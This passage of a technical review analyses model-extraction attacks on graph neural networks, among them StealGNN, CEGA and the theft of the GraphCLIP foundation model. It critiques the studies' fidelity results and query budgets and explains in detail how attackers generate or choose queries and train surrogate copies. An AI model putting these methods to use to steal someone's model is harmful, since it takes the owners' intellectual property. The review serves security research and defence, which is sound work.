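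Shen and colleagues' sampling also made the real edges less useful. Their query graph contains a random 30% of the nodes and only the edges between them. Because both ends of an edge must be in the sample, only about 9% of edges remain. On Citeseer, this leaves roughly 480 edges among 1,269 papers, fewer than one per paper. An attacker who collected a complete community from a network would keep far more of its edges.

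Finally, the two attackers used their true labels differently. The attacker without edges used them both to build the graph and to train the last part of the surrogate, while the attacker with edges used them only for the last part. An attacker with real edges could also run IDGL, either starting from those edges or ignoring them. Having edges therefore can't make an attacker worse off, and when it appears to, the attacker has used them badly.

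### Test nodes that were not new

*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* reports a problem with these experiments. Shen and colleagues describe the training nodes (20%), query nodes (30%) and test nodes (50%) as separate, but their published code draws the test nodes from the whole dataset. If it draws them evenly, about 20% of the test nodes were also in the victim's training data and another 30% were in the attacker's query graph, so only half were new to both models.

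*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* repeats the experiments with three parts that do not overlap. The victims were less accurate than originally reported. The GIN victim's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 77.2% on DBLP, another citation network, and from 92.4% to 84.4% on Pubmed. The overlap may not explain the whole drop, because the new victims also had smaller hidden layers.

The next table compares the attack with and without real edges in both studies. The victim is a GIN that returns class probabilities, and the surrogate is a GraphSAGE model. Coauthor is the network of physicists described earlier, ACM links papers that share an author, and Amazon links products that customers buy together.

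| Dataset | Original: real edges | Original: rebuilt edges | Rerun: real edges | Rerun: rebuilt edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 79.9% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Pubmed | 90.3% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| Citeseer | 80.6% | 86.2% | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| Coauthor | 94.8% | 96.0% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| ACM | 88.9% | 89.9% | 79.3% | 94.3% |
| Amazon | 77.8% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 58.6% |

The overlap did not cause the odd result. Rebuilt edges gave higher fidelity on five of the six datasets originally and on four of six in the rerun. The pattern is similar across all the experiments with a GIN victim, which cover six datasets, three types of output and three surrogate designs. Rebuilt edges were ahead in 34 of these 54 comparisons in the original study and in 38 of 54 in the rerun. (The rerun labels two sets of ACM results "Prediction". This count treats the second as the t-SNE projection, which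 is otherwise missing.)

In the original results in the table, the two conditions are never more than 5.6 points apart, but in the rerun, rebuilt edges are 15 points better on ACM and 21.5 points worse on Amazon. Overlap between queried and test nodes could have hidden part of this difference in the original results, since nodes that the attacker has already queried are easy in both conditions. But if half of the test nodes were new, overlap could at most have halved the gaps, whereas the gap on ACM grew from 1 point to 15. Other changes in the set-up or unstable training must account for the rest.

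The results on Amazon suggest unstable training. With a GraphSAGE surrogate, real edges mattered more there than on the other five networks, as might be expected because Amazon's products have more links than the other networks' nodes. But a GAT surrogate did better on Amazon with rebuilt edges (83.9%) than with real ones (72.2%). Because the direction of the difference depends on the surrogate's design, these results provide little evidence about the value of edges.

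*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* also tests its own attack with real edges and with edges rebuilt by the same IDGL method. With a GIN victim, real edges gave higher fidelity in 36 of 51 comparisons and rebuilt edges in 13, with two ties. (Three further comparisons are unusable because the results for ACM repeat a row.) This attack trains the surrogate on copies of the query graph with some edges and features removed or changed, so it may make better use of the few real edges that sampling leaves. The result supports the view that real edges are useful and that Shen and colleagues' training method did not take full advantage of them.

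### Adding edges to an incomplete graph

LDS and IDGL build a graph for an attacker who has no edges. Guan and colleagues' attack from 2024 instead starts with an existing graph and adds edges that are probably missing. PyGIP, LabRAI's software library of attacks and defences, includes a version of it called "Realistic". It works as follows:

1. The attacker queries some of the nodes and compares the features of all nodes.
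2. The attacker lists candidate edges between queried and unqueried nodes. The default settings suggest that two nodes need a similarity of at least 0.7.
3. A separate neural network, the edge model, learns from the queried nodes and their predicted classes to estimate the probability that two nodes are linked.
4. The attacker adds the candidates that the edge model considers likely, apparently those with a probability above 0.5.
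5. The attacker trains the surrogate on the enlarged graph.

The estimated edges connect queried nodes to others for which the attacker has features but no answer from the target model. Message passing lets the surrogate train on these extra features too. Attack-0 is similar, but it uses real edges and estimated features.

Zhao and colleagues included the attack in their benchmark. On Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, its average fidelity over only three runs was between 64% and 68% at every query budget, with a standard deviation of 45 points at most budgets. Two runs at about 94% and one at about 15% would produce such figures, so the attack seems to copy the victim almost perfectly on some runs and fail on others. The benchmark's version of Attack-0 varied much less on the same network and reached 80.5% at the largest budget, with a standard deviation of 4.6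 points.

These tests may put the attack at a disadvantage in two ways. The attacker already had the real edges, so the edge model had little to repair. PyGIP also simulates the victim's answers and makes 15% of them wrong by default. If the benchmark kept this default, the surrogate learned from random errors that the victim never made, which would lower the surrogate's fidelity.

The edge model also makes the attack very slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 90 minutes for one run on Cora and more than 16 hours on Coauthor Physics, while Attack-0 took less than a minute and a half on either. On Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Coauthor Physics and Photo (another product network), the attack took roughly 30 minutes per thousand nodes. At that rate, an attack on a network of a million nodes would take about three weeks.

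## Can a model be stolen without any data from its own graph?

An attacker with no features or edges from the victim's graph needs other training data. Researchers have tried a similar graph from the same field, graphs generated by a neural network, and public graphs. An attacker with a similar graph may not need to query the victim, so that case is also a baseline for the other two.

### A similar graph and no queries

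In Attack-3, Wu and colleagues train a GCN on a shadow graph and its true labels, without querying the victim model. The trained model also runs on the victim's graph, because papers in both graphs have the same features.

On Cora, the owner's part of the network had 1,408 papers and the attacker's had 1,300. (The paper also describes 1,408 papers as "about 50%" of Pubmed, which must be a mistake, since Pubmed has 19,717.) In attacks 4 to 6, the attacker also queries the model about roughly 10% of the nodes.

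| Model | Nodes queried | Fidelity: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Accuracy: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | – | – | – | – | 81.6% | 69.7% | 80.6% |
| Attack-3 | None | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Attack-4 | About 10% | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Attack-5 | About 10% | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 69.9% | 79.9% |
| Attack-6 | About 10% | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 64.9% | 73.7% |

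Attack-3 comes within one percentage point of the victim's accuracy on all three networks. However, someone who already has labelled data this similar to the victim's data has no reason to steal a model just to get a working classifier.

The fidelity of 71% to 82% comes from independent training, and it is higher than the two models' accuracies would imply. If their mistakes on Cora were unrelated, both would be right on 0.816 × 0.809 = 66.0% of papers and both wrong on 0.184 × 0.191 = 3.5%. With six wrong classes, they would pick the same one in about a sixth of those cases, which adds 0.6 points, so they would agree on about 67% of papers. The same calculation gives 50% on Citeseer and 66% on Pubmed. The measured figures are 12 to 21 points higher, presumably because the same papers are hard for both models and both confuse the same pairs of classes. A zero-query baseline therefore has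 to be measured by experiment, because estimates from accuracies alone are too low.

When Wu and colleagues enlarged the shadow graph, the surrogate's accuracy kept rising but its fidelity levelled off. They attribute this to the victim being transductive. A simpler explanation is that more correct labels improve the surrogate's accuracy without making it more like the victim. A surrogate that classified every paper in Cora correctly would agree with the victim only on the 81.6% of papers that the victim also classifies correctly.

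### What the queries bought

If F is an attack's fidelity and F₀ is the zero-query baseline, the share of disagreements that querying removed is

(F − F₀) / (100% − F₀)

Attack-3, the baseline throughout the table, reached 79.0% on Cora. Attack-0 reached 89.6%, so it closed (89.6 − 79.0) / (100 − 79.0), or about 50%, of the gap between the baseline and 100%. The figures for Attacks 0 to 2 are rough because their victim models were trained on the whole graph, while Attack-3's was trained on only part of it.

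| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 (features and edges) | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Attack-1 (features) | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| Attack-2 (edges) | 9% | Below baseline | Below baseline |
| Attack-4 (features, edges, shadow graph) | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Attack-5 (features, shadow graph) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Attack-6 (edges, shadow graph) | 0% | 6% | Below baseline |

By this measure, an attacker with a labelled shadow graph could have reached most of Attack-1's fidelity without sending a query. But the attacker in Attacks 0 to 2 has no true labels and couldn't have trained this baseline, so it starts from lower fidelity and gains more from its queries.

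### Why a shadow graph and queries combine badly

Attack-4 trains on one graph with two unconnected parts: the shadow graph with its true labels, and the queried nodes and their surroundings with the victim model's outputs. Attack-5 does the same but uses guessed edges between the queried nodes.

Attack-6 can't merge the pieces. Its attacker has no features for the victim's nodes and gives each one an identifier instead, while nodes in the shadow graph have words. It therefore combines separate models:

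1. The attacker trains one model on the victim's edges and answers, as in Attack-2.
2. On the shadow graph, they train one model on words and edges and another on edges alone.
3. A small network learns to predict the shadow graph's true labels from the class probabilities of the two shadow models.
4. To classify the victim's papers, this network combines the model from step 1 with the word-based shadow model.

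The last step seems to contradict the attack's assumption, because the word-based model can't classify a paper without its words. The results probably apply to an attacker who lacks features during the theft but has them when using the surrogate.

None of the three attacks beats Attack-3's fidelity by more than 2.2 points. On Cora, Attack-4 has the same fidelity as Attack-3 and slightly lower accuracy, although Wu and colleagues write that it improves on both. Querying more nodes hardly helped. For Attack-4, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the shadow graph, which is usually larger than the set of queried nodes and their neighbours.

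The true labels may also conflict with the victim's answers, since training on the answers leads the surrogate to repeat the victim's mistakes and training on the true labels leads it to avoid them. An attacker who wants fidelity could give the victim's answers more weight or drop the true labels once the answers arrive, but the study reports no test of either.

### StealGNN: inventing the graph

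The attacker in StealGNN, the attack by Zhuang and colleagues, has no real data and needs a service that accepts whole graphs. A generator network produces each query graph as follows:

1. The attacker draws a list of random numbers.
2. The feature generator turns the list into a table with one row per invented node and one column per feature. The attacker chooses the number of rows, which was 250 in the main experiments. All values lie between −1 and 1.
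3. The structure generator adds edges.

Zhuang and colleagues tried three kinds of structure. The simplest connects each node only to itself. Another links two nodes if the cosine similarity of their features, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, exceeds 0.1. For example, if three nodes have the features (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.5, 0.6), the first two have a similarity of 0.94 and get an edge. The third has a negative similarity to both and stays isolated.

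The last kind of generator does not use the features and treats every possible edge as an adjustable weight. It makes these weights symmetric and non-negative and scales them by each node's connections, much as a GCN does. A helper GNN steers the weights towards a useful structure. It receives the invented features with some values set to zero and predicts the original values from neighbouring nodes. The generator then adjusts the edges to reduce the helper's error.

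A service that checks its inputs could flag these graphs as abnormal. Their word features can have values such as −0.4, which are impossible for a real paper, and their adjustable edges have fractional weights, whereas real citations are either present or absent.

### Training against a victim the attacker can't see into

A query on which the surrogate already agrees with the victim teaches it little. StealGNN therefore trains the generator and the surrogate as opponents:

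min over surrogate, max over generator of D( victim(G), surrogate(G) )

Here G is the invented graph and D measures how far the surrogate's outputs differ from the victim's. In each round, the generator first takes two training steps to produce graphs that increase this difference, while the surrogate stays fixed. The surrogate then takes five steps on new graphs to match the victim's outputs, while the generator stays fixed.

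The surrogate's steps are ordinary training. The generator's are harder, because it has to know how a small change to the graph would change the disagreement. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂G · ∂G/∂θ

where L is the generator's loss and θ stands for its weights. The attacker can calculate the second factor from the generator. The first depends partly on the victim's internal weights, which the attacker doesn't have. StealGNN comes in three types that handle this differently.

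Type I estimates the missing factor by experiment. It shifts the graph slightly in a random direction u, queries the victim again and compares the losses:

∂L/∂G ≈ d · ( L(G + εu) − L(G) ) / ε · u

The number ε is the size of the shift and d the number of dimensions. The attacker averages the result over two random directions.

Type II treats the victim's answers as fixed and calculates the gradient through the surrogate alone. The surrogate's gradient approximates the victim's more closely as the two models become more alike.

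Type III trains two surrogates and a generator that produces graphs on which they disagree. If the surrogates predict different classes, at least one of them must differ from the victim. Updating the generator therefore requires no outputs from the victim. The finished copy averages the two surrogates' outputs.

All three types need only the predicted class, but this is a handicap for Type I because a tiny shift almost never changes the class the victim predicts. Zhuang and colleagues soften each answer into artificial class probabilities, but these stay the same when the answer does. Any remaining difference comes from the surrogate, and Type II calculates that exactly without extra queries. Real class probabilities would change with every small shift and make Type I's extra queries worthwhile. Types I and II performed about equally well, which fits this reasoning.

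### How many answers StealGNN uses

The minimum of 25,000 answers given earlier treats each of StealGNN's 100 queries as one graph. The algorithm that Zhuang and colleagues published, however, counts a whole training round as one query and draws a new graph at every step within the round. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the totals were several times higher:

| Type | Graphs per round, generator | Graphs per round, surrogate | Graphs in 100 rounds | Node answers |
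|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 (two steps, each with one original and two shifted graphs) | 5 | 1,100 | 275,000 |
| II | 2 | 5 | 700 | 175,000 |
| III | 0 | 5 | 500 | 125,000 |

Even Type III collects about 50 answers for every paper in the study's version of Cora, which has 2,485 papers. The attack may need fewer, since graphs of only 50 nodes still gave satisfactory accuracy, and at that size Type III would use 25,000 answers.

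### What StealGNN achieves

The next table shows Type III with adjustable edges against an inductive GCN. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues also queried the victim with its real training data and with graphs from an untrained generator. Computers is the product network from the previous section, and OGB-Arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes.

| Network | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity, untrained generator | Fidelity, real data |
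|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 81.8% | 92.8% |
| Pubmed | 76.8% | 76.9% | 95.1% | 76.5% | 97.9% |
| Computers | 80.6% | 70.2% | 83.6% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 66.8% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.9% |

Nearly all of this fidelity must come from the victim. Without data or queries, the attacker has only an untrained model, which would match a seven-class victim about one time in seven if the classes were equally common. A further test supports this: when the owner trained on 60% of Cora, the victim's accuracy rose to 88.7% and the surrogate's to 88.1%, although the attacker still had no data.

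On Cora, the invented graphs did slightly better than real data. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because real data contains noise, while the generator produces cleaner examples made for the purpose. Another possible reason is that the invented graphs yielded at least 125,000 answers, and Cora is far too small to supply that many different ones.

The attack also works almost as well without edges. On Cora, Type III reached 93.4% with isolated nodes. The GCN formula explains why this is possible. For isolated nodes, Â is the identity matrix and the victim computes

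softmax( ReLU( X · W0 ) · W1 )

W0 and W1 are the only weights the GCN learns, and both affect every answer here. A surrogate that matches the victim on isolated nodes can therefore match it on connected ones too, because the mixing step is the same fixed calculation in every GCN. GAT and GraphSAGE also learn how to treat neighbours, and a surrogate can't learn this from isolated nodes. The results on Computers are consistent with this explanation, as similarity-based edges added at most 2 points of fidelity against a GCN, but 5 to 8 against a GAT and 2 to 7 against GraphSAGE. The results on Pubmed are not, as edges added 6 to 7 points against the GCN in two of the three types and little against the other victims.

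Zhuang and colleagues report that performance drops sharply when the similarity threshold exceeds 0.11, because the graphs then have almost no edges. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that an attack with no edges did well on the same networks.

The other concerns the generator's learning rate, which they give as 0.000001. They train with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Over 200 steps, a weight would move by about 0.0002, so the trained generator should be almost identical to an untrained one. But the untrained generator did 12 to 20 points worse. Either the printed rate is wrong or the two conditions differed in some other way, so the value of training the generator is uncertain.

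Zhuang and colleagues also tested attackers who had either the real edges or the real features and invented the other. On Cora, the surrogate's accuracy was 80.5% with real edges and 81.0% with real features, no better than when both were invented. On Computers, real edges raised accuracy from 70.2% to 74.5%.

In link prediction attacks on a GCN, the surrogate's accuracy was 90.7% on Cora (victim 89.7%), 88.1% on Pubmed (victim 88.1%) and 87.5% on Computers (victim 93.8%). The study doesn't report fidelity for this task, so it doesn't show whether the surrogate copied the victim's mistakes.

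The StealGNN paper also reports fidelity of 91% to 95% against GCNs in the transductive setting. But a service that answers only for nodes in its own graph can't be queried with an invented graph, so "transductive" here can only describe how the owner trained the victim model. An attacker couldn't use StealGNN on a social network's internal model, for example, unless that model also classified graphs submitted from outside.

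### Public graphs and a much larger victim

In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked GraphCLIP, a graph foundation model with 128 million adjustable weights. Such models are trained on many graphs at once and can classify nodes in networks they have never seen. GraphCLIP learned from five networks of papers, products and Reddit users.

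GraphCLIP consists of a graph encoder and a text encoder. The graph encoder turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding. The text encoder turns a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into an embedding of the same length. GraphCLIP then chooses the class whose embedding is most similar to the node's:

class of v = the k with the highest similarity( g(v), Zₖ )

where g(v) is the node's embedding and Zₖ the embedding of the description of class k.

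The text encoder is a public language model, so the attacker only has to copy the graph encoder. They submit neighbourhoods from graphs they hold, collect the embeddings and train a surrogate encoder g′ to minimise

Σ over queried v of ‖ g′(v) − g(v) ‖²

The attacker needs no labels and none of the written graph summaries from which GraphCLIP learned.

Xu and colleagues prove a condition under which this is enough. Suppose the two encoders differ by less than ε on every queried node, and every new node lies within ε of some queried node under both encoders. The encoders then differ by less than 3ε on the new node, because the distance between the new node and the queried node under each encoder adds at most ε, and the encoders' difference on the queried node adds less than ε. Class embeddings have length 1 and lie at most 2 apart, so the difference can shift the comparison between two classes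 by less than 6ε. It follows that the models can disagree only where the victim's two highest-scoring classes score within 6ε of each other. To meet the condition, the attacker has to query nodes close to the ones it will later classify, but the queried nodes don't have to come from the victim's training data.

The study covers six scenarios. The results below are for a GAT surrogate with 2.9 million weights, and the averages are calculated from the study's figures for each network.

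| Scenario | What the attacker queries with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | All five training networks, no query cap | 83.0% average fidelity on seven new networks |
| One domain | Training networks from one field, no query cap | 85.8% on three computer science networks, using academic queries |
| Query cap | 100 to 1,000 neighbourhoods from academic networks | 50.9% to 82.9% on the same three networks |
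| Single graph | 100 neighbourhoods from the one network the attacker cares about | Accuracy close to the victim's |
| Synthesised attributes | Training networks with most features estimated | 84.2% on the seven networks |
| Unknown training data | Three other public networks | 78.6% on the seven networks |

The full attack took little computing. Training the GAT surrogate required about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 56 hours for GraphCLIP. Its average accuracy on the seven networks was 62.0%, against the victim's 62.4%. (The paper gives the gap as 0.15 points, but its own table yields 0.44.)

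In the scenario with synthesised attributes, the attacker knew the features of 10% of nodes in four of the training networks and 1% in the largest. They estimated the rest by averaging over known neighbours, much as in Attack-0. Average fidelity was 1 to 5 points higher than with all the real features, depending on the surrogate. The study reports no variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the estimates clearly did not lower fidelity. This is probably because the attacker knows the complete input behind each answer, as with guessed edges and an inductive victim. The attacker also had plenty of data, since the visible nodes alone numbered about 51,000.

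In the scenario with unknown training data, the attacker queried with networks of children's books, fitness products and computer science papers. Compared with the full attack, average fidelity fell by 3 points for the largest surrogate, a smaller version of the victim's own design, by 4 for the GAT and by 12 for a GCN. The substitutes overlapped in subject with GraphCLIP's training data, which also included Amazon products and computer science papers. None of them was a social network, however, and the surrogates lost the most fidelity on Instagram, where the GAT fell from 83.0% to 68.6% and the GCN from 81.3% to 48.6%.

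An attacker can replace the data more easily with GraphCLIP than with an ordinary GNN. GraphCLIP's features come from a language model, so the attacker can turn any text into features with the right meaning, without finding out which words the owner counted, as they would have to with word-count features.

The study lacks a zero-query baseline, although one would be easy to build. Without querying GraphCLIP, an attacker could feed each node's text into the public text encoder and choose the class with the most similar description. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 79% to 84% fidelity came from querying GraphCLIP.

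### What data is worth in queries

The experiments with a query cap come closest to showing how many queries from one source match a given number from another, because the victim and the surrogate stay the same while the source and number of queries change. Each query is one neighbourhood and returns one embedding. The table gives the GAT surrogate's average fidelity on Cora, Citeseer and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science.

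| Source of queries | 1,000 queries | 250 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-Arxiv (computer science papers) | 82.9% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| arXiv-2023 (newer computer science papers) | 76.6% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Pubmed (diabetes research) | 64.3% | 62.8% | 50.9% |
| Mixture of all three | 78.3% | 74.6% | 64.3% |

One hundred queries about computer science papers from OGB-Arxiv worked better than 1,000 about diabetes papers from Pubmed, so well-matched data helped more than a tenfold increase in queries. Pubmed was among GraphCLIP's training networks, so resemblance to the nodes the attacker wants to classify mattered more than overlap with the victim's training data. Even between the two sets of computer science papers, 250 queries from one worked better than 1,000 from the other.

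More queries can make up for a poor match. When Xu and colleagues removed the query cap and queried only with Amazon products, the GAT surrogate averaged 82.8% on the same three networks, almost exactly what 1,000 queries from OGB-Arxiv achieved. They don't state how many product queries this took. Removing the cap was not enough for every source, since uncapped queries about Reddit users gave only 70.5%.

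*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) measures how much a little private data helps an attacker. The undefended victim model classifies whole molecules from the MUTAG dataset with 94.5% accuracy. A GraphSAGE surrogate trained with outside graphs reached 76.5%, and mixing 10% private data into the queries raised this to 81.7%, closing a bit more than a quarter of the gap to the victim. Another surrogate design reached 93.4% with outside graphs alone, a far larger gain than the private data gave.

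Attacks with and without data can be compared only roughly. With real features and edges from Cora, Attack-0 used about 680 answers and reached 89.6% fidelity. StealGNN used at least 125,000 invented nodes, about 180 times as many, and reached 93.8%. On Pubmed the ratio is about 25. These ratios probably overstate how many more queries an attacker needs without data, because the victim models differed and StealGNN's fidelity was higher. Zhao and colleagues gave data-free attacks the same budgets as the others and found them competitive on most networks.

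True labels don't substitute for queries in the same way. A labelled shadow graph gave 71% to 82% fidelity without any queries, but enlarging it eventually stopped helping. The remaining disagreements between the stolen model and the victim are largely the victim's mistakes, which an attacker can learn only from the victim's outputs.

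## How few queries are enough?

Services can charge for each query or cap the number, so an attacker wants to use as few as possible. The minimum needed depends partly on what the service counts.

### What counts as one query

A service can count queries as calls to its interface, submitted graphs or node outputs. If a customer uploads one graph of 250 nodes and receives a class for each, that is one call, one graph and 250 outputs. In the attacks by Shen and colleagues, the attacker submits one node's neighbourhood at a time and receives one output, so the number of calls equals the number of outputs. A transductive service may accept only the name of a node in its own network, not a graph.

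The choice of unit matters to a service that wants to prevent theft, because a cap of 100 calls would still allow the 25,000 node outputs that StealGNN collects from 100 graphs. Only a cap on node outputs limits how many training examples an attacker can gather. The table converts published budgets into node outputs.

| Published budget | Where it appears | Node outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of Cora | Attacks 0 to 2 | 677 |
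| 25% of Pubmed | Attacks 0 to 2 | 4,929 |
| 3% of Pubmed | Budget curve, low end | 592 |
| 27% of Pubmed | Budget curve, high end | 5,324 |
| 100 graphs of 250 nodes | StealGNN | 25,000 or more |
| 2 to 20 per class, Coauthor Physics | CEGA | 10 to 100 |
| 2 to 20 per class, Cora-Full (70 classes) | CEGA | 140 to 1,400 |

Query budgets look smaller than they are when given as percentages. In the standard split of Cora, the model's owner trains on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 in total. An attacker who queries 25% of the citation graph gets labels for almost five times as many papers.

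### Diminishing returns on Pubmed

Shen and colleagues measured how the query budget affects an attack on Pubmed. The victim was a GraphSAGE model that returned embeddings, and the attacker had real edges. When the share of queried nodes rose from 3% to 27%, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.0%; the victim's accuracy was 90.9%. The attacker needed about 4,700 more answers to gain those 3.1 points.

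Additional queries help less and less because randomly chosen papers increasingly resemble those the attacker has already queried. Once a surrogate agrees with the victim on 90% of papers, nine out of ten random queries return the class the surrogate already predicts. In their 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also found that fidelity levels off at medium budgets.

The Pubmed curve doesn't show the effect of queries alone, however, because two other things grew with the budget. The attacker had a true label for every queried paper, so the number of true labels rose from 592 to 5,324. The query graph also became better connected. A random 3% of Pubmed's papers keeps only about 40 of the network's 44,000 links, while a random 27% keeps about 3,200. With 592 queries, the attacker therefore queried mostly isolated papers and still reached 83.9%, but it is unknown how much of that came from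 the true labels.

### CEGA: choosing each query from the last answers

If most random queries return what the surrogate already predicts, an attacker can use fewer by choosing them deliberately. Wang and colleagues designed CEGA for a service that charges per query and might detect large batches. They also suggest that a hospital with little data of its own could legitimately use CEGA to acquire a model that was expensive to train elsewhere.

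CEGA has three budgets. The attacker starts with two queries per class, then sends one query per round, and stops at a total of 20 per class. On Coauthor Physics, which has five classes, this means ten initial queries and 90 rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. The attacker updates an interim surrogate with the answers so far.
2. They rank every candidate node they haven't queried on representativeness, uncertainty and diversity.
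3. They query the node with the best weighted average rank.

The candidate nodes are a random 10% of each network, or 25% of Cora-Full, a citation network with 70 classes. After querying, the attacker trains a two-layer GCN on all the answers.

The experiments start with two random nodes from each class, so the attacker must know these nodes' classes before querying them. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could get partial knowledge of the classes from experts or other sources. All the methods they compare start this way, so the comparison is still fair.

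**Representativeness** is a node's PageRank, a measure that search engines made famous:

PageRank(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 · Σ PageRank(w)/L(w)

Here N is the number of candidates, the sum covers the nodes w that link to v, and L(w) is the number of links from w. A node scores highly if many others link to it, especially if those nodes have high scores and link to few others.

**Uncertainty** is the entropy of the interim surrogate's class probabilities:

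H(v) = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

In the three-paper example from the first section, paper A had probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52, which give an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes after rounding. With probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, the entropy is 0.54. CEGA gives A higher priority for querying in the first case, because the surrogate is close to guessing. The probabilities come from the surrogate, which is the attacker's own model, so this ranking uses no queries.

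Wang and colleagues also propose a slower measure, which adds random noise to the features several times and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. They prove that the surrogate's outputs are stable when the noise is low enough, but this doesn't show that such noise identifies useful queries.

**Diversity** is meant to favour kinds of nodes that the attacker has rarely queried. CEGA sorts the embeddings of the queried nodes into as many groups as there are classes and scores each candidate:

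0.8 · s( 1/(1 + δ) ) + 0.2 · s( 1/(1 + q) )

Here δ is the distance from the candidate to the nearest group's centre, q is the number of queried nodes in that group, and s rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. The first term has four fifths of the weight and favours candidates close to the centre of an existing group, which are typical nodes. Only the second term favours rarely queried groups. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the weight of 0.8 to prioritise underrepresented classes, but the formula seems to do the opposite.

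The weights of the three ranks change over time, because an interim surrogate with only a few answers is a poor guide:

| Round | Representativeness | Uncertainty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Late rounds | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Uncertainty has the largest weight from the third round onwards, so it drives nearly the whole attack.

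### What CEGA gains over random queries

Wang and colleagues compared CEGA with random queries and with AGE, a 2017 method for choosing which nodes an annotator should label. The table shows fidelity at 20 queries per class, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the approximate fidelity of a surrogate trained on answers for every candidate, calculated from the gaps the study reports.

| Network | Queries | Random | AGE | CEGA | All candidates (number of answers) |
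|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 300 | 91.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.7% (1,833) |
| Coauthor Physics | 100 | 93.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 97.7% (3,449) |
| Computers | 200 | 88.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 92.5% (1,375) |
| Photo | 160 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 95.9% (765) |
| Cora-Full | 1,400 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 78.0% (4,948) |
| DBLP | 100 | 73.9% | 77.2% | 78.5% | 88.5% (1,772) |

CEGA beat random queries by 2 to 5 points on every network. On Physics, 100 chosen answers came within 2 points of 3,449. On DBLP, 100 answers were clearly too few, since the gap was 10 points. (The budget there should perhaps have been 80, because Shen and colleagues list four classes for a network of the same size, not five.)

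CEGA's advantage over AGE was smaller, at most 2.2 points, and AGE was slightly ahead on Coauthor CS. CEGA also beat two versions of GRAIN, another method for selecting nodes to label, on all six networks. So methods designed to save money on human annotators work nearly as well as CEGA for stealing models.

Wang and colleagues then removed each criterion in turn. Removing uncertainty lowered fidelity on every network, by 1.5 points on Coauthor CS and by 13.4 on DBLP. On Physics, Computers and DBLP, queries chosen by the two remaining criteria did worse than random ones. Favoring nodes with high PageRank may lead the attacker to keep querying similar, well-connected nodes. Removing PageRank lowered fidelity by 0.2 to 4.3 points.

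Removing the diversity criterion changed fidelity by at most 0.4 points, and on Cora-Full and DBLP fidelity rose slightly. Wang and colleagues say the criterion makes results more stable. The standard deviation on DBLP was 0.9 points with it and 1.4 without, but five runs are too few to establish such a difference.

When Zhao and colleagues retested CEGA, it needed the fewest queries of any attack on homophilic networks but was unstable on Computers.

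### Preparing the surrogate before the first query

CEGA's attacker learns which nodes to query from earlier answers. Podhajski and colleagues have the attacker choose all the queries in advance. They divide the surrogate into an encoder, which turns each node into an embedding, and a head, a small network that turns embeddings into classes:

1. The attacker obtains an encoder without querying the victim.
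2. They compute an embedding for every node they hold.
3. A clustering method called K-means sorts the embeddings into as many groups as there are permitted queries.
4. The attacker queries the node closest to the centre of each group.
5. They train the head on the returned classes and leave the encoder unchanged.

In the inductive setting, the encoder is a GCN with random weights that the attacker never trains. This works better than one might expect because mixing each node with its neighbours requires no learning, and a random weight matrix scrambles the features but tends to keep similar nodes similar. Papers with similar words and neighbours therefore receive similar embeddings, which the head can learn to classify.

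In the transductive setting, the attacker trains the encoder with self-supervised learning, which uses features and edges but no class labels. Podhajski and colleagues use the LaGraph method, which masks 5% of the input during training.

They base this choice on two earlier studies that compared random and trained encoders. In both cases, a classifier learned from true labels on top of the encoder:

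| Network | Random encoder | Trained encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 93.3% | 94.0% | 0.7 |
| PPI (proteins) | 62.6% | 63.8% | 1.2 |
| WikiCS | 78.9% | 79.9% | 1.0 |
| Computers | 86.5% | 90.3% | 3.8 |
| Photo | 92.0% | 93.1% | 1.1 |
| Coauthor CS | 91.6% | 93.3% | 1.7 |
| Coauthor Physics | 93.7% | 95.7% | 2.0 |
| Cora | 69.3% | 82.3% | 13.0 |
| Citeseer | 61.9% | 71.8% | 9.9 |
| Pubmed | 69.6% | 76.8% | 7.2 |

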